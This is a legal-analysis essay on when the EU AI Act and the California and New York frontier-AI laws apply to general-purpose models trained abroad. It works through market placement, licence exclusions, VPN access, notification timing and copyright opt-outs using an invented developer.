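# Market-placement jurisdiction over AI models trained abroad

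## What can tie an AI model to a country's law?

Jurisdiction is a state's legal authority to set rules and to enforce them. Artificial intelligence complicates it because a company can build an AI model in one country, keep its headquarters in another and sell the use of the model almost everywhere else. Several governments may then want to set safety rules for the same model. Which of them can do so depends on a connecting factor, a fact that ties the model or its developer to a state's law. One such fact is the place where the developer built the model. Another is a sale to a local customer, which appeals to regulators because a developer can move its computers more easily than it can replace its customers. It is less clear whether control of a market therefore gives a government more power over a developer than control of the place where the model is built.

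Most of the working examples come from three laws. The EU's AI Act has imposed duties on companies that supply general-purpose models (those able to do a wide range of tasks) since 2 August 2025, and enforcement began on 2 August 2026 (European Commission, *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*). California's SB 53, which covers developers of the largest models, took effect on 1 January 2026 (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). New York's RAISE Act, which has much the same aim, will apply from 1 January 2027 in the amended form the governor signed on 27 March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*).

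### What a developer makes and how it supplies it

An AI model is physically a file of numbers called weights. California and New York both define a weight as a numerical parameter that training adjusts and that helps determine how the model turns inputs into outputs. This definition appears in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archive copy of the statute, and in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the RAISE amendment.

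Training finds good values for those numbers. The developer's software gives the model an example, such as a sentence with its last word missing, measures the error in the model's guess, and adjusts the weights so that the next guess will be slightly better. It repeats this over billions or trillions of examples. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the first and most computationally intensive stage, pre-training, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. A less intensive stage, post-training, then refines the model for particular uses. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Some developers own the chips and others rent them. Renting causes considerable legal difficulty because the developer never has to enter the country where the chips are located.

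Legislators in Brussels, Sacramento and Albany all chose to measure a model's size by the amount of arithmetic used to train it. Each arithmetic step, such as multiplying two numbers, is called a floating-point operation, or FLOP. The European Commission's *General FAQ* estimates that training a model with a billion parameters on a large dataset typically takes about 10^23 operations. The AI Act presumes that its strictest duties apply to models above 10^25, and the California and New York laws cover models above 10^26. The largest training runs probably passed 10^26 in 2025, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. The count is a convenient threshold because a developer can estimate it before training begins, but it does not show where the model was trained.

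When training ends, the developer has a file that is small for what it cost. Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to 华尔街见闻's *中国公司使用东南亚算力风险正在抬升*, a Chinese business article on rented computing power. At two bytes per parameter, it would take up 5.6 terabytes, which fits on one large hard disk.

Many developers sell access to the model through an application programming interface (API). The customer's software sends a request over the internet to the developer's servers, which run the model and return the answer. Because the weights never leave those servers, the developer can cut a customer off at any time. A developer can instead publish the weights for anyone to download and run (open weights), but nobody can then recall the copies. It can also keep the model for its own staff (internal deployment).

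### Why training and sale come apart

Training a model requires chips, electricity and a building, while selling it requires little more than an internet connection. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) points out that developers can build a model in one country and easily move it across borders, although the legality of training or using it may differ between countries. In the paper's example, a developer trains a model on the personal data of EU residents, probably in breach of EU privacy law, and someone unconnected with that developer then adapts the finished model for a local purpose. It is far from clear what a European regulator should do about the second person.

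Chinese companies show how far a developer's seat can be from its training site. Washington restricts exports of Nvidia's most advanced chips to China, but Chinese firms can rent the same chips in data centres elsewhere. *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (The Business Times, 2026) described companies trying to reserve more of this capacity in November 2026, for fear that Washington would close the loophole. Data-centre staff in the 华尔街见闻 article spoke of a common compromise, "train abroad, run at home", in which the heavy training goes to South-east Asia and the everyday running of the model stays in China. US export rules apply mainly to the movement of physical goods, so renting chips remotely usually breaks no US rule unless the renter is on a sanctions list, hides behind a shell company or smuggles the chips home.

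The best-known case is still an accusation. In July 2026, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote that Moonshot had accessed restricted Nvidia chips in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models" (quoted in *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3*, 2026). If Kratsios is right, Kimi K3 has a Chinese owner, was trained in Thailand on American-designed chips, and has customers in any country where Moonshot sells access.

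### Four connecting factors

A state may make rules on several grounds, which international law does not formally rank, so two or three countries can each have a good claim over one model. Under the American Law Institute's Restatement, as excerpted in H2O's *Territorial Principle*, a state may make rules for conduct within its territory and for conduct with a "substantial effect" there. Nationality is another ground. For AI models, these grounds yield four connecting factors.

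The place of training ties a model to the country where the chips are located, and the triggering event is the start of a training run there. Officials can find this event more easily than most, because a cluster of fifty thousand chips needs a large building and a lot of power. But the tie is short-lived, because once the run ends, the developer can copy out the weights and do its next run in another country. It is also unclear which country counts when a developer pre-trains a model in one and post-trains it in another.

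A company's seat is a more lasting tie. It forms when the company is founded in a country or moves its head office there, and every model it makes afterwards automatically comes under that country's rules, wherever the company rents chips or finds customers. Subsidiaries are the usual weak spot. According to *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3*, US officials have been examining whether firms exploited a loophole to ship advanced chips to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. A rule that applied to AI developers based on their seat would have the same problem.

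With market placement, the connecting factor is the first supply of the model to customers in the territory, wherever the developer trained it. The European Commission counts supply through an API, a download, a cloud service or an application, whether the company is inside or outside the EU. A lawyer can defend this as ordinary territorial jurisdiction because the supply happens in the territory, even if some of the duties concern work that the developer did abroad. But the law does not appear to reach a developer who supplies nobody there.

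Jurisdiction based on local effects can fill part of that gap. A country's law can apply because an AI causes an injury there or because someone there uses its output, even if the developer sold nothing locally. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) examines one such rule, Article 2(1)(c) of the AI Act, which covers companies outside the Union when people use the output of their AI systems inside it. The rule applies only to systems, meaning the finished products built around models, as ChatGPT is built around OpenAI's GPT models. It could apply, for example, when a bank in Madrid sends loan applications to an overseas contractor that scores them with an AI system and returns only the scores.

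The recital discussed in *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) shows that the drafters wanted to stop companies from circumventing the Act in this way. The paper also identifies a possible way around the rule. If the overseas contractor puts an employee between the AI system and the bank, the contractor can argue that a human produced the score. Basing safety rules on effects also creates a timing problem. A developer may not learn where its model's effects fall until after the harm, when a duty to test the model beforehand has lost most of its value.

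### Making a rule and enforcing it

Each of these factors can justify a rule, but none guarantees that anyone will obey it. Ryngaert, in *Jurisdiction*, distinguishes the power to make rules (prescriptive jurisdiction), the power to compel obedience (enforcement jurisdiction) and the power of courts to decide cases. Kamminga (2020), in *Extraterritoriality*, uses that term for a state's exercise of any of these powers beyond its borders. A state can often make rules about conduct abroad, but its police and inspectors generally cannot act in another country without that country's consent.

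A government can set rules that affect how companies operate abroad, but it has less power to enforce them there. For example, a company in one country might have electric kettles made in a second country and ship them to France. The EU can require that the kettles switch themselves off when they boil dry, and that the company keep records of its factory tests. It is widely accepted that such rules can affect a factory thousands of kilometres away. If the company breaks them, French officials can stop the shipment at Le Havre, remove the kettles from shops and pursue any money the company keeps in France. But they cannot enter the factory, and to reach the company's bank account in its home country they need the help of that country's courts, which may refuse.

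Someone in Paris can send requests to a foreign AI model through an API, receive answers and pay for them without anything passing through customs. Internet regulators have faced this difficulty before. *Red Teaming AI Policy* mentions lawyers in Italy and South Korea who complained that they had no leverage over American-hosted websites that carried their citizens' content.

A state can write a rule that is wider than its power to enforce it, and the power to write rules is easy to confuse with the power to enforce them. *Beyond Training* (2026), a paper on regulating AI models while they are in use, describes domestic AI law as binding on foreign providers only when they sell into the territory or operate there, and counts both the AI Act and SB 53 as examples. This is roughly right about enforcement but too narrow as a description of the laws themselves, because the AI Act's output rule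 does not require a sale and California's definition of a frontier developer does not mention California. A developer deciding whether to comply will care about both what the law covers and whether the state can enforce it.

### An invented developer

To illustrate these distinctions, suppose a company called Alder has its seat in country A and rents a cluster in country B, neither of which is the United States or an EU member. Alder uses the cluster to train a model with 3×10^26 operations, which is thirty times the threshold above which the AI Act presumes that its strictest duties apply, and three times the American threshold. If the cluster has 50,000 chips and each sustains 10^15 operations a second, the run takes six million seconds, or about ten weeks. Alder then copies out the weights, and only the chips, which it does not own, remain in country B.

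Alder earns $2 billion a year, four times the revenue threshold for the heavier duties in California and New York. It sells API access in Paris, Los Angeles and New York, and has a small sales office in each city.

Three variants of this case each change one fact. In the first, Alder publishes the weights under a licence that excludes the EU, but no technical barrier stops a programmer in Lyon from finding a copy and running it. In the second, Alder keeps the new model for its own engineers and earns its revenue from older products. In the third, Alder sells to the same customers as before but closes its sales offices and holds no assets in any of the customers' territories.

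| Connecting factor | Alder sells API access | Publishes weights, licence excludes the EU | Keeps the model internal | Sells API access, no local office or assets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Place of training | B | B | B | B |
| Company seat | A | A | A | A |
| Market placement | EU, California, New York | Places where the licence permits use; the EU is open to dispute | None, on the ordinary meaning of supply | EU, California, New York |
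| Local effects | Wherever people use the output or suffer harm | Wherever anyone runs a copy, or its output causes harm | Wherever Alder sends the output, or an accident does harm | Wherever people use the output or suffer harm |

The place of training and Alder's seat stay the same whatever Alder does with the finished model, but market placement depends on what Alder later chooses to do with it. Closing the sales offices doesn't change any of the four factors, though it does change what a regulator can do if Alder ignores a fine.

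## When is a model trained abroad placed on the EU market?

The AI Act applies to a foreign developer once that developer supplies a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the model was trained. Article 2(1)(a) covers every provider who places such a model on the Union market, whether the provider is based inside or outside the EU. This rule appears in the consolidated text of 27 July 2026, which Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy* reproduces. That text includes the amendments made the same month by the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). The Future of Life Institute's *Article 2* compares the old and new wording and shows no change to this rule.

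### Four definitions

A lawyer has to work through four definitions in Article 3 to apply the rule to a company like Alder, the invented developer with its seat in country A and a rented cluster in country B.

A provider is a person or body that develops a general-purpose model, or pays someone else to develop it, and places it on the market under its own name or trademark. Under this definition, a laboratory that trains a model but supplies it to nobody is not a provider, and neither is a company that resells another company's model under that company's name. Placing a model on the market means making it available on the Union market for the first time. Making it available means supplying it for distribution or use there in the course of a commercial activity, whether for payment or free of charge.

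Under the fourth definition, a general-purpose model displays "significant generality", can competently do a wide range of distinct tasks, and can form part of many different products. The definition excludes models that a developer uses for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market.

This last definition mentions training only as a method, referring to models that learn from large amounts of data by self-supervision, such as guessing a missing word. None of the four definitions mentions where the chips are located. If US officials are right that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 in Thailand, that does not affect whether the AI Act applies to the model. The relevant question is whether Moonshot supplies it to anyone in the EU.

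The Act also has no importer role for models, because its definitions of importer and distributor cover only AI systems. When a wholesaler brings foreign kettles into Rotterdam, EU product law treats the wholesaler as the importer, so someone in the EU is responsible even if the manufacturer does not respond. For a model, nobody has these duties if the provider does not. This gap causes much of the difficulty when a third party brings a model into the EU.

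### How general is general-purpose?

The definition in Article 3 sets no numerical threshold for generality. A recital, one of the explanatory passages at the start of the Act, suggests that a model with at least a billion parameters should count as general if it was trained on a large amount of data using self-supervision. The European Commission converted this into a measure of computation in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). The guidelines do not bind developers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission will base its enforcement on them, and *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice*, an analysis by the law firm Bird & Bird, describes them as in effect the standard for compliance.

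The Commission's indicator has two parts. The developer must have used more than 10^23 operations in training, and the model must be able to generate language, or to turn text into images or video. Developers can estimate the operations in either of two ways. One is to multiply the number of chips by the seconds they run, by each chip's peak speed and by the average share of that peak that the chips achieve. For Alder's cluster, this gives the familiar 3×10^26. The other way, for many large language models, is a rule of thumb:

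C ≈ 6 × P × D

C is the number of operations, P the number of parameters and D the number of tokens (the fragments of text the model trains on). If Alder's model has a trillion parameters and trained on 50 trillion tokens, the formula also gives 3×10^26. That is three thousand times the indicator, so the Commission's 30% margin of error is far too small to bring the model below it.

The Commission arrived at 10^23 by looking at eight models with very roughly a billion parameters each, which took between 7.5×10^22 and 6.5×10^23 operations to train. Its consultation draft had used a tenth of that figure. The Commission raised it after deciding that several of the smaller models in its sample came from academics and research non-profits and did not represent the developers it wanted to cover. When the guidelines came out, the research group Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models at the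 higher level and another 126 that might be, according to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*.

The Commission accepts that the indicator can wrongly include or exclude models. A speech-transcription model trained with 10^24 operations passes the numerical test but is not general-purpose, because it performs only one task. A smaller model can qualify if its abilities are unusually broad.

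To check a model against the systemic-risk threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations, developers must add up all the computation that contributed to its capabilities, including later fine-tuning and the generation of private synthetic data. A company that pre-trains a model in Malaysia and refines it in China must include the computation from both countries. Under a law based on the place of training, regulators would first have to decide whether the model counts as trained in Malaysia or in China.

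### Supply in the course of a commercial activity

According to the European Commission's guidelines, a developer can place a model on the market by, for example, offering it through an API or a cloud service, including it in a software library, uploading it to a public repository, handing over a physical copy or installing it on a customer's own machines. Building the model into a web chatbot or a mobile app also counts. In each case, the model must be available on the Union market for the first time. The guidelines also include certain internal uses, and Andrš (2026) warns in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that models a company never releases publicly may fall under the Act.

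For the meaning of "supply" and "commercial activity", the guidelines refer to the European Commission's *Blue Guide* (2024), a handbook on EU product rules whose current text dates from 2022. The Commission wrote it for physical products such as toys, lifts and gas burners, but the concepts apply fairly well to AI models. Supply requires an offer or agreement between at least two people to transfer ownership, possession or some other right in a finished product. It doesn't require handing over a physical object, and it includes hire and loan as well as sale. The definition therefore fits an API, where a customer in Paris pays to use the model's weights without receiving them.

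A product must be finished before anyone can place it on the market. If Alder advertises its next model in *Le Monde* while still training it, it has not placed the model on the market, even if French companies sign contracts for it. Once an ordinary product is finished, an offer aimed at EU customers is enough to let the authorities check it. If a customer orders the product directly from abroad, it is placed on the market once there is a confirmed order for a specific, finished item. An API has no individual items, so the closest equivalent is probably when Alder first opens an account for an EU customer.

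"Commercial activity" means supply in a business-related context. It does not require a profit, so a non-profit organisation can meet the test. The Blue Guide bases the assessment on how regularly someone supplies the product, the kind of product and the supplier's intentions, and generally excludes occasional supplies by charities and hobbyists. A student who posts a small model for fun is probably outside the Act. A company that gives away its weights to attract customers to its paid API is almost certainly inside it, because the free release is part of its business.

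### Weights on a foreign server

Suppose Alder publishes its weights with no territorial restriction on a public repository in Virginia. A company in Milan downloads them. Alder has no contract with the company, has received no money and may never learn its name.

Under the European Commission's guidelines, first uploading a model to a public repository "for direct download on the Union market" counts as placing it on the market. The guidelines' examples do not depend on where the repository's servers are. In those examples, the developer is the provider even when someone else hosts the file, so the repository does not take over Alder's duties.

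Alder's lawyers would reply with the Blue Guide's rule on online sales. A foreign website makes a product available in the EU only if it targets users there, meaning the seller directs its activities to a member state in some way. Relevant signs include where the seller will deliver, the languages on the site and the means of payment. A site doesn't target EU users merely because they can open it. They would argue that an English-language download page aimed at the whole world therefore doesn't target users in the EU.

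The argument that a worldwide download page is merely accessible in the EU is respectable but probably fails. The rule on mere accessibility protects a shop in Ohio whose website opens in Milan but which will not ship there. Alder's download page delivers the complete product to anyone in Milan who clicks the button, and Alder has offered it to everyone on the same terms. If worldwide availability were a defence, a developer could escape the Act by supplying the EU along with everywhere else.

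Publishing the weights openly reduces some developers' duties. Article 2(12) largely exempts free and open-source AI systems, but it does not mention models, which have a separate, narrower exemption. A provider of an open-source model need not write the technical documentation for regulators or for companies that build on the model, but it still needs a copyright policy and a public summary of its training data. The exemption applies only if the licence lets people use, change and redistribute the model and the provider does not charge for it. It does not cover models with systemic risk. Alder's model is at thirty times the 10^25 training-compute threshold above which systemic risk is presumed, so open publication would not reduce Alder's duties unless Alder persuaded the Commission that the model poses no such risk.

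### A licence that excludes the EU

Now suppose Alder's licence forbids use in the EU. A software company in Singapore takes the weights, builds a customer-service assistant around them and sells the assistant in Germany. A hotel in Munich that buys the assistant relies on Alder's model, even though Alder has sold nothing to anyone in the EU.

If Alder first supplied the model outside the Union, the European Commission's guidelines treat the model as reaching the Union market when the Singapore company places its assistant there. Alder would ordinarily be the model's provider, even though another company brought it in. But if Alder has excluded distribution and use on the Union market "in a clear and unequivocal way", including building the model into systems meant for the EU, the Singapore company becomes the model's provider instead. That company may already be the provider of the assistant,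 and CMS's *General-purpose AI models* notes that obligations can apply at both levels.

The Commission says it wants every general-purpose model used in the Union to comply with the Act. This makes sense as policy, since a developer could otherwise avoid the Act by sending all its European business through an intermediary in Singapore. The aim is harder to reconcile with the Act's wording. Under Article 3(3), a provider develops a model or has one developed, and the Singapore company did neither. Ordinary product rules would treat a company that brings in someone else's goods as an importer, but the Act has no importer category for models. The other half of the rule is also hard to reconcile with the text, because without an exclusion Alder would be responsible when another company placed the model on the market. The Court of Justice could reject either half.

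Even if the court accepts the rule, the Singapore company may be unable to comply. It would have to document training it did not carry out and summarise data it has never seen. For a model of this size, it would also have to assess and reduce systemic risks. The Commission limits the duties of companies that modify a model to the modification itself, but sets no similar limit for a company that becomes the provider because of an exclusion. A sensible firm would ask Alder for the missing documents or choose another model. Alder's exclusion may therefore keep the model out of commercial products in the EU more effectively than its wording alone could.

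The guidelines contain no sample clause and do not specify whether a developer must also block downloads. A licence that names the EU and prohibits both use and integration there seems to satisfy them, but a general instruction to obey local law surely does not. A developer that includes the right clause but markets the model to customers in Paris would have trouble arguing that its exclusion is unequivocal.

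If Alder puts the excluded weights on an open download page, the first supply may occur inside the EU. Alder can point out that making available means supply *for* distribution or use on the Union market, and its licence forbids both. A regulator can answer that the file still arrives in Lyon. The Blue Guide counts a transfer of possession and disregards intellectual property rights, and a copyright licence concerns intellectual property. Alder probably has the better argument, since the Commission expressly allows developers to exclude the EU. Alder would be much safer if it also refused downloads from EU IP addresses.

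If Alder's exclusion holds, the model has no provider when a programmer in Lyon runs a copy for her own amusement, because Alder did not supply it to the Union market and she has supplied it to nobody. If her employer builds the model into a product and sells it, the employer should be the provider on the Commission's reading, although the guidelines describe a model that changed hands outside the Union. The guidelines leave open what happens when a third party sells plain API access to an excluded model without building a system around it.

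A smaller model whose licence shuts out the EU is unlikely to qualify for the open-source exemption. The exemption requires that anyone interested be able to obtain the model freely, and the Commission gives discrimination by country of origin as an example of an unacceptable access condition. If the exclusion fails to keep the model off the EU market, the developer has all the ordinary duties.

### When a modifier becomes the provider

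A company that adapts someone else's model can become the provider of the adapted version, but the European Commission wants this to be rare. The modification must significantly change the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicator for this is whether the modification takes more than a third of the computation used to train the original model.

A third of the compute used to train Alder's model is 10^26 operations, more than most companies have ever used to train anything. A Dutch insurer that fine-tunes the model on its old claims will use far less. If Alder supplies the original in the EU, it remains the only provider of the model. This is true whether the insurer fine-tunes it in Rotterdam or on rented chips in Johor.

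A modifier that does not know how much computation the original model took, and cannot estimate it, must use a third of the relevant legal threshold, which is about 3.3×10^24 operations for a systemic-risk model and 3.3×10^22 for any other. A developer can therefore shift legal duties onto its customers by disclosing less. If Alder publishes its training figure, another company can use up to 10^26 operations on changes before it becomes a provider, but if Alder keeps the figure secret, the limit may be thirty times lower.

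The Commission's consultation draft used a fixed limit for everyone. According to Bird & Bird, the final version made the limit relative to the original model and dropped the idea that a developer's own later changes could create a new model. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) also interprets the one-third rule as applying only to downstream companies. When a customer fine-tunes a model through the developer's API, it can be hard to tell who has made the change. The Commission suggests looking at who controls the weights, which in that case would usually be the developer.

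A modifier that crosses the threshold has to document only its own changes and the new data it used. A modifier of a systemic-risk model must also notify the Commission and take on the systemic-risk duties for the resulting model. The Commission concedes that few modifications currently reach the threshold and describes the rule as mainly forward-looking.

The insurer could become the provider of the whole model even if its changes were far below the one-third limit. This could happen if it took Alder's weights from abroad, tuned them lightly and sold the result inside a product in the Netherlands, because it would have brought into the EU a model that Alder had excluded from it.

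### Users who arrive by VPN

If Alder refuses connections from EU addresses, a student in Vienna could still get in through a virtual private network (VPN), which sends traffic through a server elsewhere and can make the student appear to be in Zurich. Neither the guidelines nor the Blue Guide deals with VPNs, so the best available answer comes from the rule on targeting.

If Alder blocks EU addresses, rejects EU payment cards and does not advertise in the EU, it is not directing its activities to Austria. The student has reached the service despite Alder's efforts to prevent it. An ordinary website does not count as supply to the Union market just because anyone in Austria can open it, so it would be strange to count the student's access as supply.

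The answer changes if the block is only for show. A company that turns away Austrian addresses but accepts Austrian cards and answers support requests in German is plainly serving Austria. The difficult case is a company that knows from its billing records that it has fifty thousand subscribers in the EU and does nothing about them. The Blue Guide does not list knowledge as a sign of targeting, but its list is not exhaustive and regulators decide case by case. After years of steady income from those subscribers, the company would find it hard to argue that it had left the EU market.

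The exception for travellers mostly does not help here. Goods do not count as placed on the market if a consumer buys them while physically outside the EU and brings them home for personal use. This would fit a tourist who downloads weights to a laptop in Zurich and takes them home to the EU. It would not fit the student with the VPN, who never left Vienna, and it does not cover goods that a seller sends into the EU.

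### Output used in the Union

The student might still trigger a different part of the Act, Article 2(1)(c), which binds providers and deployers of foreign AI systems whose output people use in the Union. That rule does not mention models. A deployer is anyone who uses an AI system under their own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes.

For example, a contractor in Manila might use an AI tool to summarise medical records for a hospital in Lisbon. The tool runs on Alder's model, but neither Alder nor the toolmaker supplies anything in the EU. The contractor is a deployer of a system whose output people use in Portugal, so the Act can apply to the contractor. Alder's duties as the provider of a general-purpose model, however, depend on the model reaching the Union market, and emailing a summary to Lisbon does not put the model on that market. The output rule therefore does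 much less to regulate frontier models than it first appears to.

The output rule may also do less for systems than its drafters hoped. Under Article 3(3), the provider of a system is someone who places it on the Union market or puts it into service. A foreign company that has supplied nobody in the Union may therefore not be a "provider", in which case a rule about foreign providers cannot apply to it. The definition of putting into service could avoid this problem, because it covers supply for first use directly to the deployer "or for own use in the Union". If "in the Union" limits only own use, supply to a deployer anywhere in the world is enough. If it limits both, the output rule adds little to Article 2(1)(a) for providers. The problem does not arise for deployers, who are defined by use rather than supply.

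For now, the market-placement rule imposes fewer obligations on providers abroad than originally scheduled. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*, the July 2026 amendments postponed the obligations for high-risk systems, which include the heaviest duties the Act places on AI systems.

### Models already on the market in August 2025

Developers that placed a model on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to bring it into compliance. This extension also depends on when the model was first supplied in the EU. A developer that began selling a model in the United States in May 2025 but did not offer it in the EU until September gets no extra time. The same is true of a developer that had finished training a model by August but had not yet supplied it to anyone in the EU.

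The transition is generous to developers that qualify, because the Commission takes a broad view of what counts as the same model. Under its guidelines, a model remains the same model however its developer changes it after the large pre-training run. Bird & Bird point out that this matters for models that developers keep changing after August 2025. A company that placed a model on the market in June 2025 could fine-tune it a year later and sell the improved version under the old deadline, but a model from a new pre-training run would have to comply at once.

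Under the Blue Guide, each unit of an ordinary good counts as a separate product, so a kettle that first reaches the EU market after the rules change must meet the new rules even if its design is ten years old. An AI model has no separate units of that kind, and a customer who signs up in 2026 uses the same model as one who signed up before the deadline.

Developers do not have to retrain these older models to undo past actions where that is impossible. The Commission also accepts that some information about the training data may be missing or too burdensome to recover. Developers must disclose and justify those gaps in their copyright policy and public summary of the training data.

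## How far do EU duties reach back into foreign training?

A foreign developer that supplies a model to customers in the EU falls under the AI Act, but many of its duties concern work it did months earlier, often on another continent. It must explain how it trained the model and where the data came from, and it must have a policy on European copyright. If the model poses systemic risk, the large-scale danger that the Act associates with the most capable models, the developer must also manage that risk during training.

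| Duty | What it covers in training | When the developer must act |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation, Article 53(1)(a) | Design choices, data, computation and energy | By market placement, with later updates |
| Information for companies that build on the model, Article 53(1)(b) | Type and origin of the data, and how the developer selected them | By market placement, with later updates |
| Copyright policy, Article 53(1)(c) | Respect for owners who opted out of training | Throughout the model's lifecycle |
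| Public summary of training content, Article 53(1)(d) | Main sources of the data | By market placement |
| Notification, Article 52(1) | Estimated computation | Within two weeks of meeting the 10^25 criterion, or of learning that the model will meet it |
| Risk assessment and mitigation, Article 55(1) | Dangers that arise from development as well as from sale and use | Throughout the lifecycle |
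| Cybersecurity, Article 55(1) | The weights and the physical infrastructure | Throughout the lifecycle |

Alder can meet the documentation duties by recording what it did on its rented cluster in country B. Annex XI of the Act requires the technical file to cover the main design choices and the reasons for them, the number of operations, the training time and the known or estimated energy use. It does not expressly mention the location of the chips. Alder keeps the file and submits it only if the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, requests it.

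Under the Commission's July 2025 template, a large developer publishes a summary of its training data that lists the top 10% of the web domains it collected from, ranked by how much content it took from each. The publisher of a big newspaper in Ghent can check whether its site is listed, wherever the copying happened.

Other duties affect how a developer trains. Article 55 requires adequate cybersecurity for a systemic-risk model and its physical infrastructure. During training, that infrastructure is in a building in country B that someone else owns, so Alder would have to include requirements for guards, locks and access rules in its rental contract. It would also have to consider dangers that arise before it has any customers, such as the theft of partly trained weights.

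### When a model's lifecycle begins

How early these duties start depends on the meaning of "lifecycle", which the Act does not define for models. Under its recitals, providers should manage systemic risk across a model's entire lifecycle. In its guidelines, the European Commission dates the lifecycle from the start of the large pre-training run. The lifecycle excludes smaller experimental runs before that point but includes the developer's later changes to the model.

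Developers often make models out of other models, by training a small model on a large one's answers (distillation), storing the weights less precisely to save memory (quantisation), or merging the weights of several versions. This makes it hard to say where one model ends and the next begins, so the Commission chose a starting event that it can identify fairly easily.

The choice matters most for risk assessment. The Commission expects developers to assess and reduce systemic risk continuously, with more thorough checks at regular intervals and before key decisions. Alder's training run lasts about ten weeks, and testing only the finished model would not be enough. If a test in week six showed that the half-trained model could help someone make a pathogen, the Commission would expect Alder to deal with the problem then, even though nobody in Europe could use the model yet.

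The doctrine suits copyright less well. The Commission wants developers to apply their copyright policy throughout the model's lifecycle, which starts with the large training run. But developers usually collect most of their data before that run, so a literal reading would exclude the months they spent downloading it from the web. The Commission can hardly intend this, because Article 53(1)(c) requires a policy for identifying and respecting opt-outs, which developers have to do when they gather the data or, at the latest, when they filter it for training.

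### Notification before anything is on sale

The notification duty can arise before training begins. The two-week notification period starts when a developer learns that its model will meet the criterion, and Alder knew the size of its run when it booked the chips. Its cluster performs 5×10^19 operations a second, so the run passes 10^25 operations after 200,000 seconds, a little over two days. In its guidelines, the Commission therefore tells developers to estimate the total before the large run begins and to notify if the estimate is above the threshold. A developer with a lower estimate must keep checking its actual use.

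The notification gives the estimated computation to two significant figures and describes how the developer calculated it. The developer can add arguments that the model will not pose systemic risk, and may support them with forecasts of the model's scores on standard tests, but it bears the burden of proof. It cannot rely on safeguards it has built or plans to build, because the Commission regards those as ways of managing the risk, not as evidence that there is none. Submitting arguments does not suspend the developer's duties.

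It is unclear who has to send the notification. Article 52(1) places the duty on the provider, but Alder does not meet the Act's definition of a provider until it first supplies the new model in the EU. A model still in development also falls outside the definition of a general-purpose model, and Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before market placement from the Act. If a court applied these provisions strictly, the notification would fall due before anyone was legally required to send it.

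One interpretation is that the duty begins with the first supply, so Alder would notify when it opened its service in Paris. The reference to a criterion that a model "will" meet would still cover some cases, since a developer can plan to train a released model past the threshold. But this interpretation fits badly with recital 112, which says that developers can know before training ends whether a model will meet the threshold and is plainly meant to give early warning.

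Another possibility is that the first EU sale makes the developer late retroactively. When Alder launches in Paris, the Commission could find that the two weeks began when Alder first knew the size of the training run and expired months ago. This would be harsh on a company that trained a model for customers at home and only later considered selling in Europe, because it would have missed a deadline that did not apply to it at the time.

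The duty is better read as binding a developer that intends to supply the EU. In its FAQ, the European Commission refers to notification of systemic-risk models "to be placed on the EU market", though elsewhere on the same page it tells providers to notify "when developing" such a model. Article 54 also supports this reading, because it requires providers outside the EU to appoint a representative in the Union *before* they place a model on the market. The Act therefore uses "provider" for a company that has not yet supplied the model.

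Intention is hard to prove, however. A company that already sells older models in Paris would struggle to argue that it had no European plans for the new one, but a newcomer could argue this quite easily. Whether the Act covers a developer that never releases the model is a separate question. The Commission can fine a provider that fails to notify, but it will often discover the missed deadline only when the model goes on sale.

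### Opt-outs and the place of copying

Copyright is the hardest test of how far back the Act can reach, because a country's copyright law normally applies only within its borders. To train on a newspaper's archive, a developer has to copy it, and copyright gives owners control over copying. The EU's 2019 copyright directive makes an exception for text and data mining, the automated analysis of text and data to find patterns, but owners can opt out. For material on the web, the opt-out must be in a form that software can detect, and many owners use robots.txt, a file that lists the automated visitors a website refuses.

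Suppose the Ghent newspaper has opted out. Alder then needs the newspaper's permission to copy its archive onto a server in Frankfurt for training. If Alder uses a server in Singapore instead, Singapore's law governs the copying, and that law allows copying for computational analysis without giving owners an opt-out. A developer could therefore avoid much negotiation by copying in Singapore.

Under Recital 106 of the AI Act, any provider that places a general-purpose model on the EU market should respect opt-outs, "regardless of the jurisdiction in which the copyright-relevant acts" took place. The drafters wanted to stop companies from gaining an advantage in Europe by applying lower copyright standards elsewhere. The news service MLex's *If EU copyright and AI rules conflict over territoriality* (2025) describes this aim as preventing regulatory arbitrage, the practice of moving work to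 the country with the most convenient law.

*Copyright, the AI Act and Extraterritoriality* (Quintais, 2025) finds a conflict between copyright law, which regulates training under the law of the place where it occurs, and the AI Act, which covers any model available to users in the EU and tries to extend its copyright rules to training elsewhere. MLex reports that Quintais, a copyright scholar, thinks recital 106 creates more confusion than clarity. *How Anne Frank will (also) have a say on copyright enforcement*, a post on the intellectual property blog The IPKat, takes the opposite view. It argues that the duty in Article 53(1)(c) applies wherever the developer trained the model, and that calling it extraterritorial is a mistake. France's advisory council on literary and artistic property appointed two experts in April 2025 to study which law applies to models sold in the EU, according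 to ActuIA's *The CSPLA launches a mission on the applicable law for AI models*.

The disagreement is smaller than it looks because the Act requires a copyright policy but does not make copying in Singapore an infringement of EU copyright. If Alder ignores the Ghent newspaper's opt-out, the Commission may be able to fine Alder under the AI Act, but that does not give the newspaper a copyright claim over the copying in Singapore. Under recital 108, the AI Office will not check the training data work by work, so a developer that has a sensible policy but makes a few mistakes faces little regulatory risk from the EU.

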